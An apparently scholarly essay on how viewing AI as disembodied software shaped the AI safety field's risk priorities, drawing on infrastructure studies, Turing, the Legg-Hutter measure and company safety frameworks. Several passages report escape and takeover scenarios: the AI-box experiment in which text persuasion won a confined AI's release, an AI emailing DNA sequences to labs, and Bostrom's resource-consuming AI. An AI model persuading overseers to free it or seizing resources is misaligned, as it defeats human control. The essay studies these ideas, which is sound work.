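# How treating AI as disembodied software shaped which risks the safety field attended to

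## What it means to see AI as software or as infrastructure

The AI safety field is the loose community of researchers, company teams, institutes and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Members of the field worry about misuse, such as a system helping someone build a biological weapon, and about loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The phrase "AI safety" also has a wider use. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) notes that academics and the public often use it to mean any effort to make AI reliable, harmless and respectful of social values, while many of the people who build and finance AI tie it to threats to human existence.

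The field mostly studies models. A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and computes a response. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a training process gradually adjusts until the function predicts its training data well. Once training ends, the weights are a file that an engineer can copy to another continent and run there, with practically the same behaviour. A capability is something a model can do, such as write working code or find a security flaw, and researchers test for it by setting the model tasks and scoring the results. Compute is computing power, which people measure in arithmetic operations, chips or electrical capacity. Training and running a model both take compute, most of which is in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need.

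If a model is a portable file that behaves the same everywhere, a person can judge how dangerous it is by studying the file and ignoring the building that houses it. The disembodied view treats AI this way, as software whose risks people can judge apart from its hardware, sites, workers and owners. It goes further than the capability framing, which is the practice of describing AI risk by what a model can do. A government can adopt the framing without the view, for example by asking both whether a model could help design a weapon and who controls the data centre where it runs. The alternative to the disembodied view is to treat AI as infrastructure, meaning the shared physical and organisational systems that support other activities and usually go unnoticed while they work.

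### Three claims that critics run together

In *The Energized Enclosure of AI*, the humanities scholars Davis and Stoneman (2024) complained that people inside the AI world often voice fears for human civilisation but much more rarely consider seriously the natural resources behind AI's growth. This is a version of the omission claim, which holds that the safety field left out physical harms and distributive ones, which concern who benefits from AI and who bears its burdens. Davis and Stoneman offer an impression from their reading, and "the AI world" includes executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI as well as safety researchers. Showing that the safety field in particular left these harms out would require going through its papers and policies and counting how often they address them.

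Critics disagree more than they let on about whether the disembodied view of AI is a reason the safety field left out some risks. Some blame a habit of thought about minds and machines. Hogan and Lepage-Richer, in *Extractive AI*, argue that talk of existential risk distracts the public and policymakers from the environmental damage AI does now. Vertesi and colleagues describe a "safety decoy", in which discussing safety as a matter of technical detail draws critics' attention away from the money, ownership and alliances behind AI, whether or not anyone intends it. If they are right, the disembodied view looks more like a symptom than a cause, since it survives because it suits the firms. Their evidence that firms benefit is fair, but it doesn't show that the firms produced the research agenda. Showing that would require evidence that funding or hiring steers researchers away from particular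 questions.

The most ambitious claim, the distortion claim, is that the omission makes the field worse at judging risk, including the catastrophic risks it chose to focus on.

The omission claim can be true even if the causal and distortion claims are false. Aviation safety engineers leave out aircraft noise and baggage handlers' wages because other people are responsible for those matters, not because the engineers have an unusual view of what an aeroplane is. The causal and distortion claims both require a real omission, but neither requires the other. The disembodied view might have caused an omission that doesn't distort anyone's estimate of, say, the risk from engineered viruses, and a damaging omission might have resulted from who funded the research instead. The two claims also need different evidence. A good test of the causal claim would be to find researchers who gave up the disembodied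 view and see whether their list of risks grew. The distortion claim needs cases in which an estimate of some risk changes once it accounts for the hardware, the site or the owner.

### How working systems drop out of sight

The best-developed account of why people overlook the systems they depend on comes from infrastructure studies, a branch of the sociology of technology that took shape in the 1990s. One of its founding cases was the Worm Community System, a shared digital library for about 1,400 scientists in some 120 laboratories who studied a tiny worm. For *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 of those laboratories. Most of the biologists said they liked the software and found it easy to use, but most had not signed on. Many turned to the new World Wide Web instead, and the system never became the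 main channel of its field. The software would have done well in a test on its own. The trouble came from scarce resources, misunderstandings between designers and users, and laboratories' reliance on a single "computer person", who was often a student.

Star and Ruhleder therefore ask when something is an infrastructure, rather than what an infrastructure is. To a cook, the water system is part of making dinner. To a plumber, it is something to repair, and to a city planner, it is a variable in an equation. The pipes are the same for all three. Similarly, a programmer in another country can forget about a data centre that a neighbour cannot ignore because of the noise from its fans.

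They then list eight properties. Infrastructure sits inside other structures and arrangements (embeddedness). It supports a task without having to be reassembled each time (transparency). It reaches beyond a single event or place. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join a community, while outsiders have to study it. It shapes a community's conventions and is shaped by them, as when typists learned the QWERTY keyboard and computers inherited it. It plugs into other systems through standards. It grows on an installed base and inherits that base's limits, as optical fibre does when it runs along old railway lines. It becomes visible when it breaks.

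The property of infrastructure that matters most for AI safety is that people learn to use it as part of becoming competent members of a field. Young safety researchers, for example, learn to rent compute by the hour and quote it as a number. This habit could explain how treating AI as disembodied software shaped which risks the field attended to, without relying on any philosophy of mind. It may explain too much, since astronomers and climate modellers rent computers in the same way and nobody accuses them of treating what they study as disembodied. Still, the habit could do more harm in AI safety, where the computer is part of what researchers study as well as a tool they use.

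Star developed the ideas further in "The Ethnography of Infrastructure" (1999), which the literary scholar Martin Paul Eve summarises in *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020). She added a ninth property, that people fix infrastructure in modular increments and never all at once. She calls on scholars "to study boring things", such as disease codes and telephone books, because those who skip them "miss essential aspects of distributional justice and planning power". Her example is a staircase, which most people climb without thinking but which blocks a wheelchair user. She also tells researchers to look for invisible work, such as nursing tasks that fade "into the wallpaper" when nobody notices them, but warns that hospital accountants can cut those tasks once somebody writes them down.

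This view of infrastructure leads to a method that the historian of science Geoffrey Bowker named "infrastructural inversion" in 1994. A researcher puts the hidden supporting systems in the foreground and studies how they shape what depends on them. Star and Ruhleder compare this to the switch between figure and ground in a trick picture. The contentious step is to give changes in these systems the causal weight that historians usually give to inventors and ideas. JoAnne Yates, for example, treated the file folder as a central factor in how American managers came to control their firms.

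Bowker's own example is the International Classification of Diseases, the list governments use to record causes of death. In *The History of Information Infrastructures*, Bowker (1996) found that administrative needs and paper forms had shaped the list, though it looks like plain medical knowledge. For a long time it kept to 200 headings because a standard census sheet had 200 lines. The 1938 edition gave suicide on railways its own entry, which suited railway authorities who wanted to count these deaths. Under a 1932 rule, if a patient had two equal causes of death, such as cholera and leukaemia, officials were to record the one more useful to the state. Some of these choices had consequences that nobody foresaw. Older statistics kept only the underlying cause of each death and dropped the contributing ones. Historians looking for early cases of AIDS could therefore hardly find any, since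 those deaths were recorded under the various infections that had killed the patients.

The form had no place for the pattern of AIDS, though no one meant to hide it. Any official list of AI risks could have a similar gap. In 1996, Bowker also objected to the phrase "information age" because he thought it draws attention away from the material bases and work practices that information depends on.

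### From a smart speaker to an atlas

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) was the first widely known study to examine the infrastructure behind an AI product. It starts with an advertisement for the Amazon Echo, a voice-operated speaker, in which a woman carrying a sleeping child asks Alexa to turn on the hall lights. Crawford and Joler mapped everything they could find behind that exchange in one large diagram, accompanied by an essay in 21 parts. The diagram follows the material resources, human labour and data behind a single Echo, from ore in the ground to electronic waste. They trace the lithium to the salt flats of Bolivia and Chile, and the labour to mines, assembly lines, outsourced workers who label training data, and scrap heaps. They also treat the speaker's owner as a worker of sorts, because each repeated or reworded question gives Amazon information about how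 well Alexa did.

A scale of incomes runs along one edge of the diagram. Citing Amnesty International, Crawford and Joler report that cobalt miners earned about a dollar a day and that some were as young as seven. A child on that wage would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, made in one day in early 2018. The comparison makes the inequality plain, but it is a weak measure of the Echo's part in it, because Bezos's fortune came from the whole of Amazon and cobalt is used in batteries for many other products. The diagram shows links, but not what share of each harm is due to AI. Crawford and Joler call a full accounting almost impossible.

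Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, turned the diagram's approach into a general argument. She argues that AI research inherited Descartes' split between mind and matter, which led people to understand AI as "disembodied intelligence". She instead defines AI as an industry made of natural resources, fuel, labour, logistics and classifications, and concludes that it is "neither artificial nor intelligent". Models have since become capable enough that the second half of that slogan is hard to defend, but the first half still holds, because even a highly intelligent machine can depend on copper and coal.

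Crawford argues that each way of defining AI sets a frame for how people measure, value and govern it. Someone who looks only at algorithms will conclude that only technical progress matters and will overlook the computation it requires. She adds a second explanation for this narrow, abstract view, which is that it serves the people who hold power over technology and capital. She does not choose between the two causes, an inherited idea and a present interest. They would call for different remedies, since better philosophy might correct a mistaken idea but would do little about the interests of those who benefit from it.

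Crawford opens with the story of Clever Hans, a horse that amazed Germany around 1900 by tapping out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading small changes in the questioner's posture and breathing. Crawford takes the lesson to be that intelligence never exists apart from its surroundings, and that owners, newspapers and officials all helped make Hans seem intelligent. One could take nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. Pfungst's first clue was that Hans rarely answered correctly when the questioner did not know the answer or stood far away. He found the explanation by separating the horse from its surroundings, as a careful capability test tries to do with a model, though he had to suspect the surroundings before he knew what to remove.

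### One chatbot answer, layer by layer

When somebody asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, the question travels over the internet to a data centre, where software splits it into short pieces of text. Chips then run these pieces through the model's weights, doing billions of multiplications for each new piece of the reply, and choose that piece, usually with a little randomness. They repeat this until the reply is complete. The electricity they use turns into heat, which a cooling system has to remove.

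Many of the data centres that run AI use water. Davis and Stoneman cite a report that the Iowa data centres behind GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, took 6% of their district's water in the month before the company finished it. AI hardware also requires mined minerals, and Hogan and Lepage-Richer list cobalt, nickel, lithium and several rare earths among them. AI depends on human labour too. Before the chatbot could reply politely and decline to describe atrocities, workers had to read and label examples. Some of these workers were Kenyans who earned less than $1.50 an hour for sorting accounts of murder and abuse.

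To test the model, evaluators ask it many questions like this one and score its replies. The table shows how much of the chain that score reflects.

| Layer | Its part in the answer | What a test of the model picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights turn the question into a reply | Skills, errors and refusals, as far as the questions probe them |
| Chips | They carry out the arithmetic | Speed, and how much extra computing time improves the reply |
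| Building | It houses, cools and guards the chips | Nothing, unless it breaks down |
| Grid | It supplies the current | Nothing, unless it breaks down |
| Water | It carries off heat | Nothing |
| Mines | They supply the metals | Nothing |
| Data workers | Their labels and ratings steer the training | The effect of their judgements on the replies, and nothing about their pay or health |

A test that scores a model's answers can reasonably leave out the power station that supplies its electricity. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, the answer depends only on the model's weights, the question and the random draws. Switching from coal to wind power would not change it. Treating AI as disembodied software is therefore almost exactly right for harm caused by what an answer says, such as bad advice about medicines, but it doesn't cover harm caused by producing the answer,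 such as pollution from the power station. The omission becomes a problem only when people treat the score as a verdict on the whole system.

The two kinds of harm are not quite separate, however. One copy of a model that finds security flaws is a useful assistant, but a hundred thousand copies working on the same day pose a different problem. Whether anyone can run that many depends on chips and power and on who controls them, so a test of the weights will give the same result in both cases.

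The layers are also less neatly stacked than they look in a table. *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure* (Larkin, 2013), a review of anthropological work on infrastructure, gives the computer as an example: electricity is the infrastructure of the computer, but computers regulate the transmission of electricity, so each is the infrastructure of the other. The electricity also depends on oil production, financial markets and labour, while the computer depends on software protocols and on people learning how to use it. A list of seven layers is only one way to divide up these dependencies.

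### When everyone can see the data centre

Larkin's review also contains the most serious objection to the account so far. Star had written that infrastructure is by definition invisible until it breaks, and many studies repeated the claim. Larkin calls this a partial truth and, as a description of infrastructure in general, "flatly untenable". Infrastructure ranges from the invisible to grand spectacle. Mongolians knew electricity as "Lenin's light" because the socialist state wanted them to see it and know whom to thank. Residents of a Mumbai slum named two water pipes after the political parties whose politicians had supplied them. When Indonesia launched its first satellite, President Suharto pressed a button set among the jewels of a ceremonial dagger. Larkin wants scholars to ask who makes infrastructure visible or invisible, and why, instead of assuming that it is hidden.

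AI has moved a long way along that range. Data centres are now a public controversy, with residents and politicians fighting over where they go and how they affect electricity bills. AI companies have also spoken publicly about energy and emissions. Altman said at Davos in January 2024 that AI would need an energy breakthrough, and later that year Google reported that its greenhouse gas emissions had risen 48% since 2019 and linked the rise to AI, as Davis and Stoneman recount. It is now hard to argue that safety researchers overlook data centres because they cannot see them.

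If invisibility caused the omission, the field's list of risks should have begun to change once data centres became famous. If the list stays the same, invisibility was probably never the main cause. A better explanation would be a deliberate judgement that other risks are worse, a division of labour, or money. A softer form of the disembodied view could still explain an unchanged list, because researchers may know that data centres exist without counting them as part of what makes AI risky.

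The visible part of AI's infrastructure is also selective. Companies announce data centres by their size, in gigawatts and billions of dollars, but don't publicise the mines and labelling offices in the same way. The announcements signal to investors and governments who is ahead, which fits Larkin's idea that infrastructure carries meanings apart from its function. Vertesi and colleagues similarly argue that the staged roll-out of data centres helps make AI's future look inevitable. A figure in gigawatts doesn't show whose bills rise or who gets the tax revenue.

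Larkin also has a warning for the critics. He writes that discussing an infrastructure is "a categorical act", in which the analyst decides which parts of an endless network to examine and which to ignore. Crawford and Joler made such a decision when they put Bolivian salt flats on their diagram, and a company makes one when it tests only the weights. Neither side can justify its choice by appealing to what AI "really" is, and Vertesi and colleagues even call that whole debate a decoy. For any layer, we can still ask whether AI changes the harm done there. The case for including a mine in an account of AI risk is fairly weak if it would have sold the same ore to a battery maker, and much weaker than the case for including a river that a data centre draws down in a dry summer.

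## How theories of intelligence left out hardware and energy

Crawford traced the idea of disembodied intelligence to Descartes. The texts that AI safety researchers drew on are far more recent, so it is easier to check what they left out and why. Several of them separate intelligence from the machine that produces it, usually for a stated reason.

### Turing's teleprinter

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In its best-known form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing suggested using a teleprinter so that voices would not give the players away. He wanted to draw "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He thought it would be as unfair to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition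 as to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

Turing also separated thinking from the material of the machine. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century computer that Babbage never finished, was designed to be entirely mechanical. It would still have been a digital computer, so Turing concluded that electricity could not matter in theory. Any digital computer with enough storage and the right program, he argued, can imitate any other, "considerations of speed apart". In setting speed aside, Turing left out most of what a modern data centre is for. A mechanical computer could run a chatbot in principle, but it would take longer than a human lifetime to produce the first word.

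Turing returned to hardware when he considered how to build such a machine. He guessed that playing the imitation game well would take about a billion binary digits of storage, when the computer he used in Manchester had fewer than 200,000, and that sixty programmers might write the program in fifty years. In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points to a 1948 report in which Turing called building a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine. Turing set this aside as too slow and impractical, and proposed seeing what a "brain" more or less without a body could do in games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. His 1950 paper ends by recommending that researchers try both approaches.

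Turing left out the body largely for convenience. Brooks (1991) argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the founders of a line of research know such choices are assumptions, but newcomers tend to forget this and treat a limit of the available computers as a principle.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles gives ideas a larger part in this history. Her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) traces "how information lost its body". She describes Turing's test as an "erasure of embodiment" that AI researchers went on to repeat. In her account, the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener helped them do so by defining information as distinct from whatever carries it. In Shannon's version, the information in a message depends on how improbable that message is among all the possible ones, so a sentence carries the same amount in ink as in radio pulses. Hayles argues that it was then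 a small step to imagining information as a "bodiless fluid". Nearly four decades after Turing proposed his test, the roboticist Hans Moravec was proposing that a computer could hold a person's consciousness.

Hayles is good on how alike these texts are, but Shannon's mathematics did not require anyone to treat information as a bodiless fluid. Other people added that interpretation. Shannon's theory also gives the rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages, which depends on the power of the signal, so engineers who used the theory every day had to think about power.

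### The Legg-Hutter measure

Turing's game tests whether a machine resembles a person. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for any system, from a fly to a superhuman machine. They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions. Their formula is

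Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game of chess. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
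- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment of 10 bits counts for 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits for about a millionth.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its universal intelligence.

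The weights follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it receives almost no reward outside chess.

Suppose, to keep the sum short, that E has only two environments, and that two agents earn the same rewards as each other in each one. One agent runs on a small chip and the other on a hall full of them.

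| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in the simple environment (3 bits, weight 1/8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected reward in the more complex one (5 bits, weight 1/32) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| Power | 20 watts | 20 megawatts |
| Energy for 1,000 moves of one second each | 0.0056 kWh | about 5,600 kWh |

Agent B uses a million times as much energy for the same score. If the two machines also choose the same actions in every situation, they are a single agent in the formula, because π stands for a pattern of choices rather than a machine.

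Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence. Other researchers had included them, an addition Legg and Hutter called "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if every real machine has limits, there is no need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Nor would a rat that could learn and reason like a human count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This seems right as an account of what "intelligence" means. In the same passage, they also called efficiency, meaning the most intelligence per unit of computing, a key goal of AI research.

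The formula can easily account for harm an AI does by acting, but not for harm done by running it. An environment can reduce the reward for an action that drains a river, but it cannot reduce the reward for the electricity an agent used while deciding, because it receives only the action from the agent.

The measure had a link to industry through Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test, which is hard because no program can calculate K exactly. They argued that without a precise definition the field would lack reliable ways to measure progress. Critics have raised other objections. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's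 razor.

### An ideal agent outside its world

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised some years before the measure it inspired. AIXI begins with every environment a program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards any that contradict its observations. It then works out which course of action would bring the most reward on average across the rest, takes the first step, observes the result and starts again. No physical computer could do this, and Legg and Hutter present AIXI only as a theoretical ideal.

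Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI "a Cartesian dualist". Crawford's complaint about Descartes thus has some support from Hutter, who invented AIXI. AIXI is like a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not live inside the game. Nothing in the environment can alter its method of choosing actions. A flood in the data center could end AIXI's rewards but could not damage its reasoning, because the equations give that reasoning no physical location.

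The proofs that AIXI learns well assume that the true environment is among those it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a world containing a second AIXI is not among them, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. The proofs therefore do not apply to such a world.

### An AI confined to a text channel

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, did more than anyone to spread the argument that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. They wrote mostly in prose but kept the same parts: an agent, a goal and a world to act on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes Bostrom's 1998 definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom left open whether it would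 run on a computer or cultured brain tissue.

In the thought experiment of the confined AI, engineers seal an AI in a room and let it communicate with one guard, by text alone. The guard only has to keep refusing to let it out. The AI can argue, make threats or offer a cure for the guard's sick child. In 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI over text chat, and the first two volunteers who played the guard both agreed to release him. The players kept the conversations secret, and a human persuading another human in a game is weak evidence about machines. But the results cast doubt on the assumption that cutting an AI off from everything except text would make it safe. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and persuades somebody to mix the products, which gives it its first tools in the physical world.

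The AI in the thought experiment communicates through a channel as narrow as Turing's teleprinter. Turing used the barrier to stop the interrogator from judging by looks, whereas the engineers use it to contain the danger. In both cases, everything of interest happens in the exchange of words. The thought experiment treats the room's chips and power supply as background, which is reasonable because the source of the copper will not affect whether the guard gives in. But it usually also leaves out who employs the guard and whether the owner would profit from letting the AI out, which could affect the outcome a great deal.

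Electricity had one role in these early worries about control, as something people could switch off. In a 1951 radio broadcast, Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, a distant precursor to later proposals to govern AI through its computing hardware.

### Infrastructure profusion

Bostrom wrote a lot about hardware. Much of Bostrom's 1998 paper defining superintelligence is about estimating the computing power of the human brain and when computers will match it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second while processors run at billions of cycles a second, and that a computer can fill a warehouse while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Bostrom also described an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The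 program's design used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. An engineer who treated that system as pure software would have missed how it worked. Yudkowsky, by contrast, doubted in a 2008 essay that large computers were what made AI possible, a view that looks weaker now that the leading models need enormous data centres.

In these theories, hardware matters because of what it lets an AI do. *Superintelligence* discusses the material this hardware would consume under the name "infrastructure profusion", where an AI turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for its goal. Even a harmless goal can lead to this. Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and converts the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.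 More hardware makes success more likely, and the goal gives the AI no reason to stop. Asking for a fixed quantity doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that has made exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it counted correctly and can always use more equipment to check.

Critch and Krueger trace this worry to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. Their own version does not require superintelligence. An AI that copied itself and used up the Earth's resources faster than people could respond might destroy humanity without being smarter than humans, much as a virus kills its host. Machines don't need the oxygen, liquid water and narrow range of temperatures that humans do, and can work under the sea or on Mars.

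The omission claim is therefore wrong if it means that the safety field never thought about what AI consumes. The field's best-known catastrophe scenario, Bostrom's infrastructure profusion, is about an AI consuming resources. But it doesn't lead naturally to concern about today's data centres, because companies decide to build those, whereas Bostrom's AI makes the decision itself. A researcher looking for dangerous goals in a model will find nothing to correct in one that answers questions politely, even if cooling its hardware depletes a river. The scenario also doesn't raise the question of who benefits and who is harmed, because it harms everyone. Other work does consider this question. Critch and Krueger list the economic displacement of humans among the social conditions that could lead to disaster, and open by saying that fair distribution of AI's benefits could permanently improve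 human welfare.

### Putting the agent back into the world

If the causal claim is right, researchers who give up the disembodied view should start to notice more risks. The nearest thing to a test is *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Demski and Garrabrant reject the picture of an agent that stands outside its world, which they find "all over our current best theories of rational agency". They compare Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible version of it in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is also made of the same material, so the world can alter her and she can alter herself.

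Even simple choices become puzzling for Emmy. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. Before choosing, it searches for proofs of how much each choice would yield. If it takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because any statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is false. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem to show that a program with enough time can prove this statement before it chooses, and that it then takes the $5 because of the proof. AIXI avoids this problem because it never has to treat its own decision as a fact about the world.

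Demski and Garrabrant's list of problems grew to include how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor, change itself without losing its goals, and stop one part of itself from working against the rest. It still left out pollution, mining and wages. This counts against the claim that the field overlooked those subjects because it treated AI as disembodied. It does not settle the question, because Demski and Garrabrant gave up only part of the disembodied view. Their agent has a size and is made of parts, but it has no owner, geographic location or electricity supply.

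Hutter's later work is similar. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with everything else. They prove that, for some adversarial sequences of actions, it can fail to learn even that the world copies its last move, though a standard correction to the probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment. They think more highly of another version, reflective AIXI, which also places the agent inside the world, but its "main (serious) limitation" is that it still assumes unlimited computing.

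### Dreyfus, Brooks and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking disembodied AI since the 1960s. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people cope with the world through bodily skill and background know-how that they could never write down as rules. On his account, we recognise a chair partly because we have bodies that sit. He concluded that progress on programs that follow explicit rules would stall.

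Brooks came to a related view by building robots. Earlier robots, such as Shakey in the late 1960s, built a model of the room, made a plan in it and then moved, "excruciatingly slowly". Brooks's robots reacted to the world directly through their sensors. He also thought that the standard computer, with one fast processor fetching data from a large passive memory, had shaped how researchers pictured thought. His argument resembles Bowker's infrastructural inversion because it explains a theory of mind by the equipment available to its authors.

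*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, and that software environments such as operating systems make cheaper test beds. Turing had made the same practical argument. Models trained mainly on text have since achieved far more than Dreyfus expected of machines without bodies, but they learned from examples, and he was mainly criticizing programs that relied on hand-written rules.

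Dreyfus and Brooks asked whether intelligence needs a body. They did not ask what the body costs or who mined the metal for it, although critics of the disembodied view sometimes treat them as allies. A robot that feels its way across a room may have cobalt in its battery, but neither Brooks's theory nor Legg and Hutter's covers the mining of that cobalt.

### From a narrow theory to a narrow field

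People who leave something out of a theory don't have to ignore it elsewhere. An astronomer can treat the Earth as a single point when calculating its orbit and still worry about floods.

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) argues that each branch of AI research has its own limits on what people may think of as "in scope", which in practice means what they can model. A companion paper, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), describes AI safety as working at "the highest level of generality" and urges it to move on from narrow thought experiments about paperclips. If they are right, researchers could leave out energy use by habit, because their usual models have no variable for it, without anyone judging it unimportant.

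The comparison with two less abstract branches of AI research complicates this explanation. Researchers on fairness in machine learning worry mainly about unequal treatment by automated decisions, and those who work on robots and self-driving cars worry mainly about accidents. Some in the second group study fair electricity prices for power grids that software helps to run, but not for the power the software itself uses. As Andrus and colleagues describe them, none of the three branches treats AI's own consumption as a central concern. This suggests that AI research in general neglected the subject, and that the safety field's abstractions may have worsened the neglect but did not cause it.

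Some authors stated the limits of their own scope. Critch and Krueger write in their preface that they neglect many social issues and that this is "in no way intended as an appraisal of their importance". Brooks's account of how assumptions get buried suggests that such a warning may be lost, because a student who picks up one of their twenty-nine research directions and skips the preface will never see it.

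## How company safety documents came to sort risks by capability

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a document on what the model can do and how the company tested it. This used to be a research paper but is now more often a system card, a long report on the model's abilities, faults and safeguards. Since 2023 the leading companies have also published safety frameworks, which are policies on which severe risks they track and what they will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. Critch and Krueger warned in a preface that their list of topics was incomplete. A safety framework has more practical effect than their list because employees use it to decide which tests to run and whether to release a model.

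### Energy in the GPT-3 paper

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, has a short section on energy use next to its discussions of misuse and bias. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with tens of petaflop/s-days for GPT-2, which had less than a hundredth as many weights. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. The paper says that "we should be cognizant of the cost and efficiency of such models". It adds that a trained model is cheap to run, since GPT-3 could write 100 pages using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity.

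OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 did not say how much electricity the training had used or estimate its emissions. A year later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) put them at 1,287 megawatt-hours and the equivalent of 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide. OpenAI helped with the electricity estimate by measuring the power its chips drew and the overhead of the data centre. At 0.4 kilowatt-hours per 100 pages, GPT-3 would have to write about 320 million pages to use as much electricity as its training did. The emissions figure is less certain, because it assumes the average American mix of power sources for a model that OpenAI trained in Microsoft's cloud.

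These papers treated energy mainly as a matter of efficiency. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reported that GLaM, a Google model with seven times as many weights as GPT-3, took 2.8 times less energy to train, and that Google's purchases of renewable energy cut the remaining impact to zero. That zero applies to Google's carbon accounts, but buying wind power in one place doesn't clean the air around a gas plant in another. Efficiency figures also don't show who lives near the plant.

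In March 2023 OpenAI stopped publishing the figures needed to estimate a model's energy use. Its GPT-4 technical report omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The accompanying system card discussed weapons, hacking and whether the model could acquire resources for itself, but also privacy, disinformation, overreliance and effects on jobs. OpenAI's release papers thus stopped covering energy at a time of growing secrecy, and there is no sign that a new theory of intelligence prompted the change. Meta, by contrast, continued to publish estimated training emissions in the model cards for its Llama models, whose weights anyone could download.

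OpenAI's release documents now largely follow its safety framework. In the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promises to publish, for major releases, the scope of its tests, the results for each category of risk it tracks, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive context. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) fits this pattern, with headings on the Astra model's hacking ability, the safeguards, resistance to abuse, alignment and monitoring, and what will change for users. It has no heading for energy, as one would expect if energy played no part in the decision to release.

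### From a threat scenario to a halt

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) came out. The paper describes the core of a good framework as an if-then rule. If a model reaches a certain level of risk, usually judged by its capabilities, the company must have protections of matching strength, and it should pause if it cannot provide them. OpenAI's procedure for biological weapons is an example.

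1. OpenAI chooses a domain, in this case biological and chemical capabilities.
2. It writes a threat scenario, such as terrorists with only basic technical training using the model to make a known pathogen.
3. It sets capability thresholds. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can make a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help.
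4. It tests the model on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release. Testers use a version that hardly ever refuses, because they want to know how much a determined attacker could get out of it.
5. It applies safeguards. At the High level, OpenAI must have protections against misuse before release, as well as security against theft. At the Critical level, it must halt development until it has specified good enough protections.

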